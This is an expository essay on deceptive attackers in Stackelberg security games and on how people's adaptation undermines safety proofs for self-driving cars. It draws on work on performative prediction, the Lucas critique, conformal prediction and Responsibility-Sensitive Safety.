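Random patrols avoid the weakness of a profile because the defender chooses the patrol probabilities assuming the attacker already knows them. In practice, an attacker sees a limited number of patrols and has to estimate the probabilities. Assuming a fully informed attacker may therefore overstate the danger, and a defender might gain by exploiting the attacker's ignorance.

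Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, proved a limit on that gain for zero-sum games, in which whatever the attacker gains the defender loses. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the attacker has seen k patrols, then planning for exactly k observations instead of full knowledge gains the defender at most a constant multiple of

√( ln(mdk) / k )

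where m is the number of guards or patrols and d is the largest number of targets that one of them can cover. The number of targets doesn't matter. The proof rests on two facts. An attacker who misjudges the probabilities in a zero-sum game can only do the defender a favour, so the plan for a fully informed attacker always delivers at least what it promised. And after many observations the attacker's estimates are usually close to the truth, which leaves the defender little ignorance to exploit.

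The limit on the defender's gain falls slowly as the attacker makes more observations. For one guard who covers one target at a time, the constants in the proof give a limit of about 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.17 after 1,000, on a scale 2 points wide. An attacker who saw one patrol a day would need more than three months to make 100 observations. Blum and colleagues also constructed games in which the defender could gain almost half a point because the guards covered very many targets compared with the number of observations.

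Defenders who don't know whether an attacker is watching can sometimes use the same plan in either case. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that a plan made for an attacker who watches is also a Nash equilibrium strategy against one who doesn't, provided that guards who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it. ARMOR's problem at Los Angeles airport met this condition.

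Outside zero-sum games, a defender can do better by considering what the attacker has seen. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* describes experiments in which people attacked after a limited number of observations. The defender did better with a plan that allowed for anchoring bias, here the tendency of people who know little to start by assuming that all the defender's options are equally likely. Blum and colleagues give an example of a non-zero-sum game in which a defender who plans for a fully informed attacker does almost half a point worse, even when the attacker has made many observations. They consider zero-sum payoffs a mild assumption because several deployed systems, including PROTECT, use them. But the assumption doesn't hold in Kar and colleagues' poaching game, where a poacher who travels a long way gains less from a hippo than the park loses.

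## Attackers who teach the defender a false model

Most of these security schedules require an estimate of what an attacker would gain or lose at each target. A defender who doesn't know these payoffs can try to learn them by committing to one patrol plan after another, seeing which target the attacker picks each time, and working out which payoffs would explain those choices. This assumes that the attacker responds honestly. An attacker who knows the defender is learning can respond as someone with different payoffs would, and so teach the defender a false model.

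### Pretending not to want the best target

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with one guard and two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 at either target, while the attacker gains 3 at A and 1 at B. If the guard is at the attacked target, both sides get nothing.

If the guard spends a share a of the time at A and the rest at B, attacking A is worth 3(1 − a) to the attacker and attacking B is worth a. An honest attacker chooses A when a is below 3/4 and B when it is above. The defender can find this switching point by trying different values of a, and then settle there. Both targets are then worth the same to the attacker, who by the usual convention breaks the tie in the defender's favour by attacking A.

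Now suppose the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1. The attacker switches to B as soon as a exceeds 1/2, so the defender settles on an equal split.

| Attacker's behaviour | Time guarding A | Time guarding B | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| Pretends A is worth 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |

The lie doubles the attacker's gain and the defender's loss. The defender can't detect it, because an attacker who really valued both targets at 1 could have made the same choices, including the final attack on A.

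### Why the best lie leads to the maximin strategy

The equal split is the defender's maximin strategy. Gan and colleagues proved that in any security game of this kind, whatever the attacker really wants, there is an optimal lie that leads the defender to a maximin strategy. The defender gains nothing by learning from the attacks in that case, because a maximin strategy depends only on the defender's own payoffs and can be calculated without observing any attacks.

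More guarding at a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so the attacker wants the target they plan to attack to have as little guarding as possible, which means leaving the defender with as low a payoff there as possible. But no lie can push the defender's expected payoff below the maximin value, because the defender can secure that value against anyone. The maximin strategy can give each target just enough guarding to reach this value, and none to targets where even a successful attack would do less harm. The attacker can then choose their favourite target and face as little guarding there as any lie could achieve.

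The lie can also be simple. If the defender's maximin strategy guards every target some of the time but none all the time, the attacker can pretend to gain whatever the defender loses, which makes the game look zero-sum.

*Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (Nguyen and Xu, 2019) proves the same main result and gives an example, with three targets and one guard, in which a lie leaves a target with no protection. Against an honest attacker, the guard spends a third of the time at each target, and the attacker gains 1/3 by attacking the third one. With the best lie, the attacker gets the guard to leave that target completely and gains 1. The attacker would gain 2 from an unguarded first target, but no lie can achieve that. The defender would lose 3 from a successful attack there, and so would always move some protection back.

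### What the result depends on

Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps up the lie even after the defender has settled on a plan. An attacker willing to stop pretending can do better, which is the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem again. In the two-target game, the attacker could behave as if A were worth only 1/9. The defender would then guard A 10% of the time and B 90%, expecting an attack on B. A surprise attack on A would gain the attacker 2.7 on average, compared with 1.5 from keeping up the lie. It would also reveal the deception, but that may not matter to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

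They also ignore what the attacker gives up while the defender is learning. If the guard is at A 60% of the time, for example, the liar has to attack B for 0.6 when attacking A would yield 1.2. In this game, the attacker never loses more than 1 by giving a false response, and gains 0.75 per attack from the lie once the defender has settled. The attacker would therefore recover the loss from ten false responses within 14 later attacks. Ignoring that loss is reasonable for poachers who set snares every week, but not for an attacker who will strike only a few times.

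Finally, the defender has to find the false payoffs believable. If the defender knows that A is worth at least 2 to anyone, the attacker can't pretend it is worth 1. If the attacker claims 2, the defender guards A two-thirds of the time, and the attacker gains 1 instead of 1.5. In simulations, Nguyen and Xu let attackers lie only within a narrow range or about some of the targets. Attackers gained more when the range was wider or they could lie about more targets, although each additional target tended to add less.

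Even rough intelligence about an attacker's aims can therefore limit the damage. But the maximin result still holds if the defender has to allow for an attacker whose payoffs are the exact opposite of the defender's. A security agency can hardly rule out such an attacker, since some attackers want to cause as much harm as possible.

A defender can avoid the problem by not learning from the attacker, for example by choosing a plan that works reasonably well across a range of possible payoffs. Gan and colleagues point out that attackers can't manipulate such plans, but that the plans are weaker because they use less information.

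### Committing to a policy

The lie works because the defender always plays the plan that looks best given the payoffs they have learned. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender instead commit in advance to a policy, a rule for how to respond to each type of attacker. The attacker knows the policy and chooses which type to imitate.

In the two-target game, suppose the defender guards A 50% of the time and B 49% of the time when an attacker seems to value both targets at 1. An attacker who really has these values would gain 0.50 from A and 0.51 from B, and so would attack B. An attacker who is only pretending to have them must also attack B to keep up the pretence, and gains only 0.51, less than the 0.75 from being honest. Attacking A would gain 1.5 but expose the lie, so this remedy fails against an attacker who doesn't mind being found out.

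The defender can't simply take 1/100 off B in every plan. If they did, an attacker could pretend that A was worth 99. The defender would then guard A 99% of the time and leave B unguarded. The attacker could attack B and gain 1, and the defender would lose 1, twice as much as from the original lie.

A good policy has to deal with all the believable lies together. To extend the example, suppose A might be worth 1, 2 or 3 to the attacker. The table shows the defender's best policy.

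| Value of A the attacker acts on | Time guarding A | Time guarding B | Target attacked | Gain if A is really worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | A | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | A | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | Just under 1/2 | B | Just over 1/2 |

An attacker who values A at 3 now gains nothing by lying. The defender has to guard A less than they would against an attacker known to be honest, or this attacker would pretend to value A at 2. The defender loses 1/3 against this attacker, compared with 1/4 if the attacker could not lie and 1/2 if the defender ignored the possibility of lying.

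Gan and colleagues score a policy by dividing the defender's payoff by what the defender would have got from an honest attacker, and taking the lowest ratio across all attacker types. They first shift the payoffs so that none is negative. In the three-type example, with 1 added to every payoff, a defender who ignores lying scores 2/3 and the best policy scores 8/9. When the list of possible types is finite, their algorithm finds the best policy efficiently, and under that policy every attacker does best by being honest.

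The researchers tested this on randomly generated games with 100 types of attacker. When all the types were random, the defender lost very little by ignoring lies. When they added the type that makes the game zero-sum, the best policy did much better than ignoring lies, and sometimes recovered nearly all of what the defender would have got against honest attackers. This fits their theorem, since the added type was the ideal one for the others to imitate. It also suggests that accounting for lies helps mainly when the defender can't rule out an attacker whose only aim is to do harm.

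### A defender who acts as if boundedly rational

The algorithm needs a list of possible types. When that list is infinite or unknown, Gan and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb based on quantal response. Rahman and colleagues used quantal response to describe the attacker's mistakes, but here the defender behaves as if it were making the mistakes.

The defender plays the usual plan for the type they have learned. That plan usually leaves several targets tied, and a perfectly rational defender would steer the attacker towards the tied target that suits the defender best. Under the rule of thumb, the defender instead picks one of them at random, using the quantal response formula with the defender's own payoffs. The choice doesn't matter to an honest attacker, who values the tied targets equally, but it matters to a liar because the targets are tied only under the false payoffs.

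In the two-target game, an attacker who pretends to value both targets at 1 would have to attack B half the time. This lowers their average gain from 1.5 to 1, which is still more than the 0.75 they would get by being honest. The rule therefore makes this lie less profitable but doesn't stop it. In the simulations with the zero-sum type, the rule usually did better than ignoring lies but worse than the best policy.

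### Lies in other Stackelberg games

The maximin result depends on the two sides having opposite interests at every target. Nguyen and Xu use a simple game to show how it can fail. Two people want to go out together but prefer different events. The leader gets 2 if both go to the opera and 1 if both go to the basketball, and the follower's payoffs are the reverse. Both get nothing if they go to different events.

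An honest follower ends up at the opera with a payoff of 1. If the follower pretends that the game is zero-sum, the leader plays the maximin strategy, choosing basketball two-thirds of the time, and the follower gets 4/3 by going to the basketball. But the follower does best by pretending to want basketball whatever the leader does, which in effect makes the commitment that the leader was supposed to make. The leader then chooses basketball too, and the follower gets 2.

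*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower can use such lies to teach the leader to accept any outcome that gives the leader at least the maximin payoff, but none that gives it less. The follower can therefore choose whichever outcome they like best at or above that level.

Their example of how much a follower can gain by lying is equivalent to dividing a prize worth 1. The leader demands a share, and the follower either accepts the rest or walks away and receives a different benefit. If that benefit is really 0.1, the leader can demand 0.9 and leave the follower 0.1. A follower who behaves as if walking away were worth 0.99 gets 0.99 instead, nearly ten times as much. This ratio grows as the true benefit gets smaller.

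*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* had earlier let the follower choose only from a limited list of false payoffs, so the follower could find the best lie by trying each one. Birmpas and colleagues allowed any false payoffs and showed that the follower can still compute the best lie efficiently. They also showed that, by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of its own payoff, the follower can choose false payoffs that leave the leader with only one best plan, so the lie doesn't depend on how the leader breaks ties. A leader therefore can't rely on the calculation being too difficult. But the follower needs to know the leader's payoffs, so keeping those secret should make lying harder.

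### Making attackers look erratic

A defender who knows the attackers' payoffs may still need to learn how rational they are. In *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, Nguyen, Sinha and He (2020) study a defender who fits a single rationality parameter, λ, to the attacks of a whole group. This is realistic for poaching, because rangers usually can't tell whose snares they have found. Most of the attackers in the model don't try to deceive the defender, but one is perfectly rational and chooses bad targets on purpose while the defender is collecting data. Once the defender has settled on a plan, this attacker picks the best target.

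The standard way to fit λ is to match the average payoff of the predicted attacks to that of the observed ones, so each deliberately bad attack lowers the fitted λ. Suppose there are two targets whose payoffs differ by one unit, and honest attackers have a λ of 2, so they choose the better target 88% of the time. If a deceiver carries out 30% of all attacks and always picks the worse target, the better target's share falls to 62% and the fitted λ to about 0.5. By varying how often they pick each target, the deceiver can produce any fitted λ from about 0.5 to 2.4, but the honest attacks in the data keep it within that range.

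The four-target example from the previous section shows why a deceiver would want the defender to estimate a low λ. A defender who thinks attackers choose almost at random puts the guards where they prevent the most damage on average. With two guards, this means guarding targets 3 and 4 all the time. A rational attacker then hits target 2 and gains 2, and the defender loses 2 instead of the 0.5 they would have lost by planning for a perfectly rational attacker.

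Nguyen, Sinha and He found the same pattern in simulations with 40 targets. The deceiver pushed the fitted λ very low and gained substantially at the defender's expense. The damage grew quickly as the deceiver's share of attacks increased, and was smaller when the honest attackers were more rational.

Butler, Nguyen and Sinha (2021), in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, propose a way to correct for this. For any true λ of the honest attackers, the defender can calculate the λ it would learn if the deceiver acted optimally. A higher true λ never leads to a lower learned one, so the defender can work backwards from the learned λ to a range of possible true values. The defender then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result over that range. In simulations, this significantly improved the defender's results, even when the range was wide.

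But the correction is itself a model of the attacker. It requires the defender to know what share of the attacks came from the deceiver, and it assumes that the deceiver expects a defender who takes the data at face value. Butler and colleagues defend the second assumption by citing evidence that people in experiments rarely reason many steps ahead about each other. That evidence is less reassuring when the deceiver is supposed to be perfectly rational, because such a deceiver could learn about the correction and plan around it.

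### Deception over many rounds

In these models of poaching, the defender learns once and then keeps the same plan. Nguyen and Sinha (2023), in *Behavioral Learning in Security Games*, consider a defender who refits the model after every round, as rangers might after each season. The attacker can make only a limited number of attacks per round and must weigh the immediate loss from a bad target against the later benefit of misleading the defender. Unlike Gan and colleagues, Nguyen and Sinha count the attacker's losses while the defender is learning.

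In the simulations, the attacker still gained a lot by lying. To plan the lies, the attacker has to predict how the defender will react to each attack. The attacks remained highly effective even when the attacker assumed the wrong learning method for the defender, so keeping the software secret may not protect the defender much.

### Attackers who are too impatient to lie

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) presents a way for a defender to learn from attackers who care less about the future than about the present. The defender deliberately reacts slowly, so attackers have to wait a long time to benefit from a lie.

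Suppose the attacker values a payoff one round from now at γ times the same payoff today, where γ is between 0 and 1. An attacker with a 10% chance of dropping out after each round might have a γ of 0.9. If the defender waits D rounds before reacting to an attack, a lie told today can't affect the attacker's payoffs until then. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything the attacker could earn from that point on is worth at most

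γ^D / (1 − γ)

today. The attacker will never sacrifice more than this amount for the sake of a lie. With γ at 0.9, a delay of 51 rounds brings the limit below 0.05. With γ at 0.99, the defender needs 757 rounds, and no delay is long enough for an attacker who doesn't discount the future at all. Gan and colleagues' attacker is of this last kind, because they count only the payoffs after the defender has finished learning.

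A delay doesn't rule out small lies, so the defender also needs a learning method that tolerates them. Haghtalab and colleagues' method looks for the plan that makes the attacker's best option as unattractive as possible. If the attacker chooses a target, the defender concludes that the target needs at least as much guarding as it has now, less a small margin in case the attacker is lying. The defender repeats this with different plans to narrow down how much guarding each target needs.

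Waiting is also less costly than it sounds, because the defender can try a new plan for one round and play the best plan found so far during the delay. Over T rounds with n targets, the defender's total shortfall compared with knowing the attacker's payoffs from the beginning grows roughly in line with

n · (log T + 1/(1 − γ))

so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. A defender who doesn't know γ can run several copies of the method with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and combine their results, at the price of a somewhat larger shortfall.

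The method needs many attacks to learn from, so rangers who find snares every week might be able to wait 51 rounds, but an airport can't. It also works best against people who need quick results, such as a poacher with bills to pay, whereas an organised group that spends years preparing may have a γ very close to 1.

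## What a safety proof still says after people adapt

If an attacker teaches a defender false payoffs, the defender can correctly calculate the best patrol plan against an attacker with those payoffs, but the real attacker has different ones. A car's safety proof can fail in a similar way when people adapt, because the mathematics is still correct but assumes that people behave as they did before.

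### A true theorem with a false assumption

In an invented example, a pedestrian waits at a kerb as a driverless car approaches. Stepping out would save 5 seconds. The pedestrian thinks there is a 1% chance that the car will hit them, which would be as bad as losing 1,000 seconds. Stepping out is therefore worth

5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5

seconds on average, and waiting is worth 0. Under quantal response with λ = 0.8, the pedestrian steps out with probability

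1/(1 + e^(0.8 × 5)) ≈ 1.8%

The car fails to stop for one in 100,000 of the people who step out. Its designer rounds the 1.8% up to 2% and proves that if at most 2% of pedestrians step out, and the car fails to stop for at most one in 100,000 of those who do, it hits somebody in at most one encounter in 5 million.

Over the following months, pedestrians come to believe that the car always stops. Stepping out is now worth the full 5 seconds, so they do it with probability

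1/(1 + e^(−0.8 × 5)) ≈ 98.2%

The risk per encounter rises about 55-fold, from one in 5.6 million to one in 102,000, even though λ hasn't changed and people weigh their options exactly as they did before.

The theorem is still true after people adapt, because their new behaviour makes its assumption false without affecting the proof's reasoning. The designer can apply the theorem to a real street only if the assumption holds there, and rechecking the proof can't confirm that.

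The pedestrians' new belief is almost right. At the true failure rate, stepping out loses them a hundredth of a second on average, and someone who knew that rate exactly would still step out 98.2% of the time. Before, they thought the car was a thousand times more dangerous than it was. The 2% assumption held only because of that error, and people see evidence against it every time the car stops.

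### Which assumption failed

After people adapted, the measured frequency of 2% was no longer accurate, but the response law and physical limits, such as a pedestrian's top speed, still held. However, a designer who used the response law but treated the payoff of −5 as a constant would have been just as wrong as one who relied on the 2%.

The designer could try to make the proof hold whatever people believe about the car. If λ is at most 0.8 and stepping out saves at most 5 seconds, the probability that someone steps out is at most 98.2% whatever they believe, so the risk is at most one in 102,000. Assuming that everybody steps out gives a limit of one in 100,000 with no behaviour model at all, so a response law that has to allow for every belief adds almost nothing to the safety proof.

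Even the car's failure rate depends partly on how pedestrians behave. Engineers measured it with people who stepped out at the distances then usual. Pedestrians who trust the car may step out closer to it, leaving it less room to brake. If that raises the failure rate to one in 20,000, the risk per encounter is about 273 times the original figure.

### What happens if λ changes too

People who cross the same street every day may also become more consistent in their choices, which would raise λ. The table shows how often pedestrians step out at three values of λ.

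| λ | Believe in a 1% chance of a crash | Believe the car always stops | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.9% | 88.1% | 7-fold |
| 0.8 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 55-fold |
| 1.6 | 0.03% | 99.97% | About 3,000-fold |

A high λ makes the street safer while people fear the car, because they seldom step out by mistake. Once they trust the car, they no longer see stepping out as a mistake, and a high λ means they seldom wait. Risk would therefore increase most when a designer had found a high λ and taken it as reassuring.

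If λ changes along with the belief, it makes little difference to the final risk. For pedestrians whose λ started at 0.8, the risk rises 49-fold if λ falls to 0.4 and 56-fold if it rises to 1.6.

Refitting λ without updating the assumed belief would hide the fact that people had learned. Suppose half the pedestrians have learned that the car always stops, and pedestrians overall now step out 50% of the time. An analyst who still assumed a payoff of −5 would get a λ of 0 and conclude that people now choose at random. Once everybody had learned, the fitted λ would be −0.8, as if people preferred the worse option.

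### Lucas's argument about economic policy

The classic statement of this problem is Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time compared policies by simulating them in models fitted to past data. Lucas pointed out that such a model consists of decision rules that people choose partly in response to policy. A new policy therefore changes the model used to predict its effects.

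One of his examples is inflation. Firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general rise for extra demand for its own product. In simplified form,

output above normal = b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years. A single year of 4% inflation then raises output by 1%, and the data appear to show a stable trade-off between inflation and output. If the government makes 4% permanent, firms come to expect it and the extra output disappears. The value of b also falls when the general price level becomes more erratic, because firms then attribute less of any price rise to their own market. Expected inflation corresponds to the pedestrian's belief about the car, and b corresponds roughly to λ.

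Lucas stressed that a model can make good short-term forecasts and still be useless for comparing policies. The same applies to models of behaviour in traffic. Pham and colleagues' quantal response model matched recorded driving better than a model of perfectly rational drivers. But the people in those recordings were reacting to the cars around them, so the match is weak evidence of how they would treat a car that drives differently.

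The economist Robert Lucas argued that people's responses are easier to predict when policy follows a fixed rule that everyone understands. For a car company, this would mean announcing how its self-driving cars behave and seldom changing that behavior. Announcing that the cars always yield would help people exploit them, but the company could then measure how people behave once they know, and base its safety proof on those measurements.

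How much people's behaviour shifts in practice is an empirical question. Keynesian economists later tried to measure such shifts, and argued that these shifts were not the main cause of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

### Refitting the model until it settles

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a customer may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This is a policy-induced distribution shift, meaning that a system's own behaviour changes the data it encounters.

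The usual response is to refit the model to the new data, put it into use and repeat. The process may reach a stable point, which is a model that fits the data produced by its own use better than any other model would:

θ* = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ*)} [ℓ(Z; θ)]

Here θ is the model's settings, D(θ*) is the distribution of data when the model with settings θ* is in use, and ℓ is the loss, such as prediction error. Refitting at a stable point gives the same model.

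Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

where ε limits how strongly the data react to a change in the model. The other two numbers describe the loss: γ is a minimum for how sharply it curves as the settings change, and β is a maximum for how fast its slope changes with the settings or the data. For squared prediction error, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1.

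Suppose a car predicts the share θ of pedestrians who will step out, and the higher its prediction, the more gently it drives. Gentler driving encourages more people to step out, so the actual share is 2% + εθ. The first model predicts 2%.

- With ε = 0.5, refitting gives 3%, then 3.5%, then 3.75%, and settles at 4%.
- With ε = 0.9, it settles at 20%, but each refit closes only a tenth of the remaining distance.
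- With ε = 1.2, the share keeps growing until everybody steps out.

When the condition fails, refitting may also cycle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, so refitting alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A patrol scheduler would do the same if it always sent its only guard to the gate attackers had just used, and they always switched to the other gate.

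A model can also appear to settle and then start changing again. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) reports this in a simulation of three vehicles that kept a safety margin around one another. The margins met the researchers' test for convergence after four rounds of refitting, but began to change again when the refitting continued.

### Why a stable point can be a bad one

A model at a stable point fits the behaviour its own use produces, but that behaviour can still be dangerous. At the kerb, a refitted model would correctly predict that 98.2% of pedestrians step out. Further refitting would change nothing, and the risk would stay 55 times as high as at the start. At the stop sign, a car that predicts other drivers will go, and so waits, is also at a stable point. The other drivers do go, so its prediction is always correct, but it loses its turn each time.

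A stable point can even be the worst model available, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed. In a simple version of their example, the model has one setting, θ, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Using it produces the data point z = 0.75θ, and the loss is

−θz + θ²/2

Substituting 0.75θ for z gives a loss of −0.25θ². The best settings are therefore −1 and 1, with a loss of −0.25, and the worst is 0, with a loss of 0. But each refit holds z at its latest value and minimises the loss over θ, which gives θ = z. Starting from 1, refitting gives 0.75, then 0.56, and so on towards 0, the worst setting.

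In this example γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.75, so the condition for convergence holds. Perdomo and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a stable model can be from the best one, which is tight when the data react weakly. Miller and colleagues point out that this limit can be too loose to be useful. Here it allows a distance of 1.5, although no setting is more than 1 away from the stable point.

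Finding the model with the lowest loss wouldn't necessarily make the street safe either. If the loss measures only prediction error, it can be low even when every pedestrian steps out into the street, because that behavior is easy to predict.

### Why statistical guarantees fail as well

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adds an error margin to a prediction without assuming anything about how people choose. Suppose an engineer records how far 99 pedestrians strayed from their predicted paths, and the 90th smallest distance is 0.8 metres. The next pedestrian then has at least a 90% chance of staying within 0.8 metres of the predicted path.

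This works if the 100 distances, including the new one, are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new distance then has an equal chance of holding any rank from 1 to 100, and so a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. With N recordings and an allowed error rate of α, the margin is the k-th smallest distance, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Using the margin can break exchangeability. A car that keeps 0.8 metres further away drives differently from the car that collected the data, and pedestrians may react to the difference. If they do, the next distance is no longer equally likely to hold each rank. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot warning system that misses at most a chosen share of failures, but the guarantee covers only new runs of the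 policy that produced the data.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly a margin can fail. In its simulation, a pedestrian moved away from a car, faster when the car was closer. The researchers wanted the pedestrian to stay within the predicted area 90% of the time. The figure fell to nearly zero when they calibrated the margin once and kept it. The same happened in the early rounds when they recalibrated each time, because each margin was based on behaviour around the previous version of the car.

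The researchers deliberately made the test hard by using a predictor that ignored the pedestrian's reaction to the car. A pedestrian can also leave the predicted area without being hit, especially when moving away.

Binny and Dixit found that a margin calibrated only once can be too narrow or too wide. With three vehicles, the true positions fell outside the margin in 40.4% of predictions, compared with a target of 10%. With two vehicles, they fell outside it in only 0.3%, compared with a target of 15%. The car with the margin never collided in the two-vehicle test, but the shift hurt its progress. It failed to reach its goal within 30 seconds in 9.5% of runs, sometimes because the vehicles were deadlocked.

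### Two metres less room

The cut-in recordings show how a shift could affect a proof about real traffic. Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h when the one in front, having just cut in, brakes as hard as the car behind can. At the median gap ahead of human drivers, 9.57 metres, the car behind avoids a collision only if it starts braking within 0.69 seconds. At the median gap ahead of the Waymo, 7.58 metres, it has 0.55 seconds. An automated car that took 0.6 seconds to react would avoid the collision at the larger gap but not at the smaller one.

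Whether the proof's assumption fails depends on the gap length it uses. An assumption that at most 15% of gaps are under 5 metres holds ahead of both human drivers and the Waymo. An assumption that at most 52% are under 10 metres holds ahead of human drivers but fails ahead of the Waymo, where 68% of gaps are that short.

The smaller gaps around the Waymo could come from drivers who have learned to exploit it or from its steady following distance. The second assumption is false there either way, but the cause affects what engineers should do next. If the following distance is the cause, they can measure the gaps around the Waymo and use those figures until the software changes. If drivers are learning, the new figures may soon be out of date too.

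### When a fixed model is good enough

A designer might still defend a fixed model by arguing that people adapt slowly, adapt only a little, or don't want to get hurt.

Lucas called the hope that people adapt slowly "both false and misleading". It is false because some changes have an immediate effect. For example, if a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people start spending a larger share of their remaining income right away. It is misleading because harm that arrives slowly still counts. Drivers can also react quickly. In Soni and colleagues' trial, the average gap participants accepted fell by more than a second after they read one favourable note about the car.

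Engineers can manage slow adaptation if the proof has some slack and they keep measuring. Suppose 1% of the pedestrians at the kerb learn each month that the car always stops, so the share who step out rises by about one percentage point a month. A proof that assumes at most 2% step out will fail within a week, while one that assumes at most 5% will last about three months. Engineers need to count how often people step out, because crashes are too rare to reveal the change in time. Even after the 55-fold increase, there would be only one crash in about 102,000 encounters.

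*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) provides a way to measure whether adaptation is small. It uses the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event between the old behaviour and the new. The probability that a conformal guarantee holds falls by at most that distance. If 5% of the pedestrians have learned, the share who step out rises from 1.8% to 6.6%, so a guarantee about who steps out that held 90% of the time will still hold at least 85.2% of the time. Many systems could tolerate that loss, but the same change multiplies the crash risk by 3.7, so a shift that is small for a 90% guarantee can be large for a guarantee about rare crashes.

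By this measure, the cut-in gaps shift by at least 21.5 percentage points, a figure that comes from sorting them into just three groups: under 5 metres, 5 to 10 metres and over 10 metres. If a 90% guarantee is calibrated on cut-ins ahead of human-driven cars, the result can therefore guarantee no more than 68.5% ahead of the Waymo.

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a known limit on how strongly people react to keep risk below a chosen level through every refit. Mahrous and Di Pietro define L as a limit on how far behaviour shifts for each unit of change in the model. If L is 1 or more, no method that uses a finite amount of data can guarantee useful predictions at the stable point in every possible environment. Below 1, the data needed grow in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires four times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 requires 100 times as much.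 These are worst-case results, so a guarantee may still be possible on a particular street where people react strongly.

A second simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, in which one drone flew among five others, gives some support to the argument from self-preservation. Even a margin calibrated only once kept the drone safe in every test flight. The researchers explain that the other drones had trained together to avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little when the first drone's policy changed. Binny and Dixit's three vehicles were also trying to avoid one another, but their positions fell outside the margin four times as often as intended. Still, they collided in only 2.3% of runs, compared with 35% when none of them kept a margin. Trying to avoid collisions therefore prevented many crashes but did not keep the vehicles' behaviour predictable.

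The pedestrians at the kerb still considered a crash as bad as losing 1,000 seconds, but they stopped believing that stepping out would cause one. Self-preservation therefore restrains people mainly when they think the car can't stop in time. Someone who expects a 50% chance of being hit values stepping out at −495 seconds, and under quantal response will almost never step out. A safety proof can rely on this restraint if people judge stopping distances well, which small children can't. But it can't rely on self-preservation to make people wait when the car has plenty of room to stop, and the car can't get through unless some of them do.

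## Guarantees designed to survive adaptation

A safety proof survives adaptation if its assumption stays true whatever people learn. To achieve this, engineers have tried assuming only limits on how people move, or having the system widen its predictions when people behave unexpectedly. They have also tried leaving room in advance for people's reactions, or letting the system risk no more than its opponents have already given away. People who adapt can still do some damage under each approach.

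### A following distance for the worst case

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its rule for following another car assumes only a limit on how hard the driver in front brakes, and nothing about what that driver wants.

Suppose the front car is travelling at speed v_f and brakes as hard as the rule allows for, at b_max. It stops after v_f²/(2b_max) metres. The rear car, travelling at v_r, takes ρ seconds to respond and may still be accelerating at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder. The safe distance is the difference between the two stopping distances, or zero if that is negative:

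d = v_r·ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Comparing where the cars stop is enough because the formula allows for the rear car braking less hard than the front one. Once the front car is slower, it stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

If both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s² and the braking rates are 4 and 8 m/s², then

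d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

Whenever the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has to start braking within its response time. It then either gets back to a safe distance or stops without hitting anything. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and physical motion. It also turns the proved model into code for simulations.

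The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed braking limits. If the front car might brake at 10 m/s², the distance rises to 45 metres. If there is no limit on its braking, the distance is 65 metres, as if the front car were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic couldn't flow normally at that distance, and want regulators to set the limits. Better brakes also help, since a rear car that can always brake at 8 m/s² needs only 13 metres, without assuming anything more about the driver in front.

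### Cut-ins and the cost of always braking

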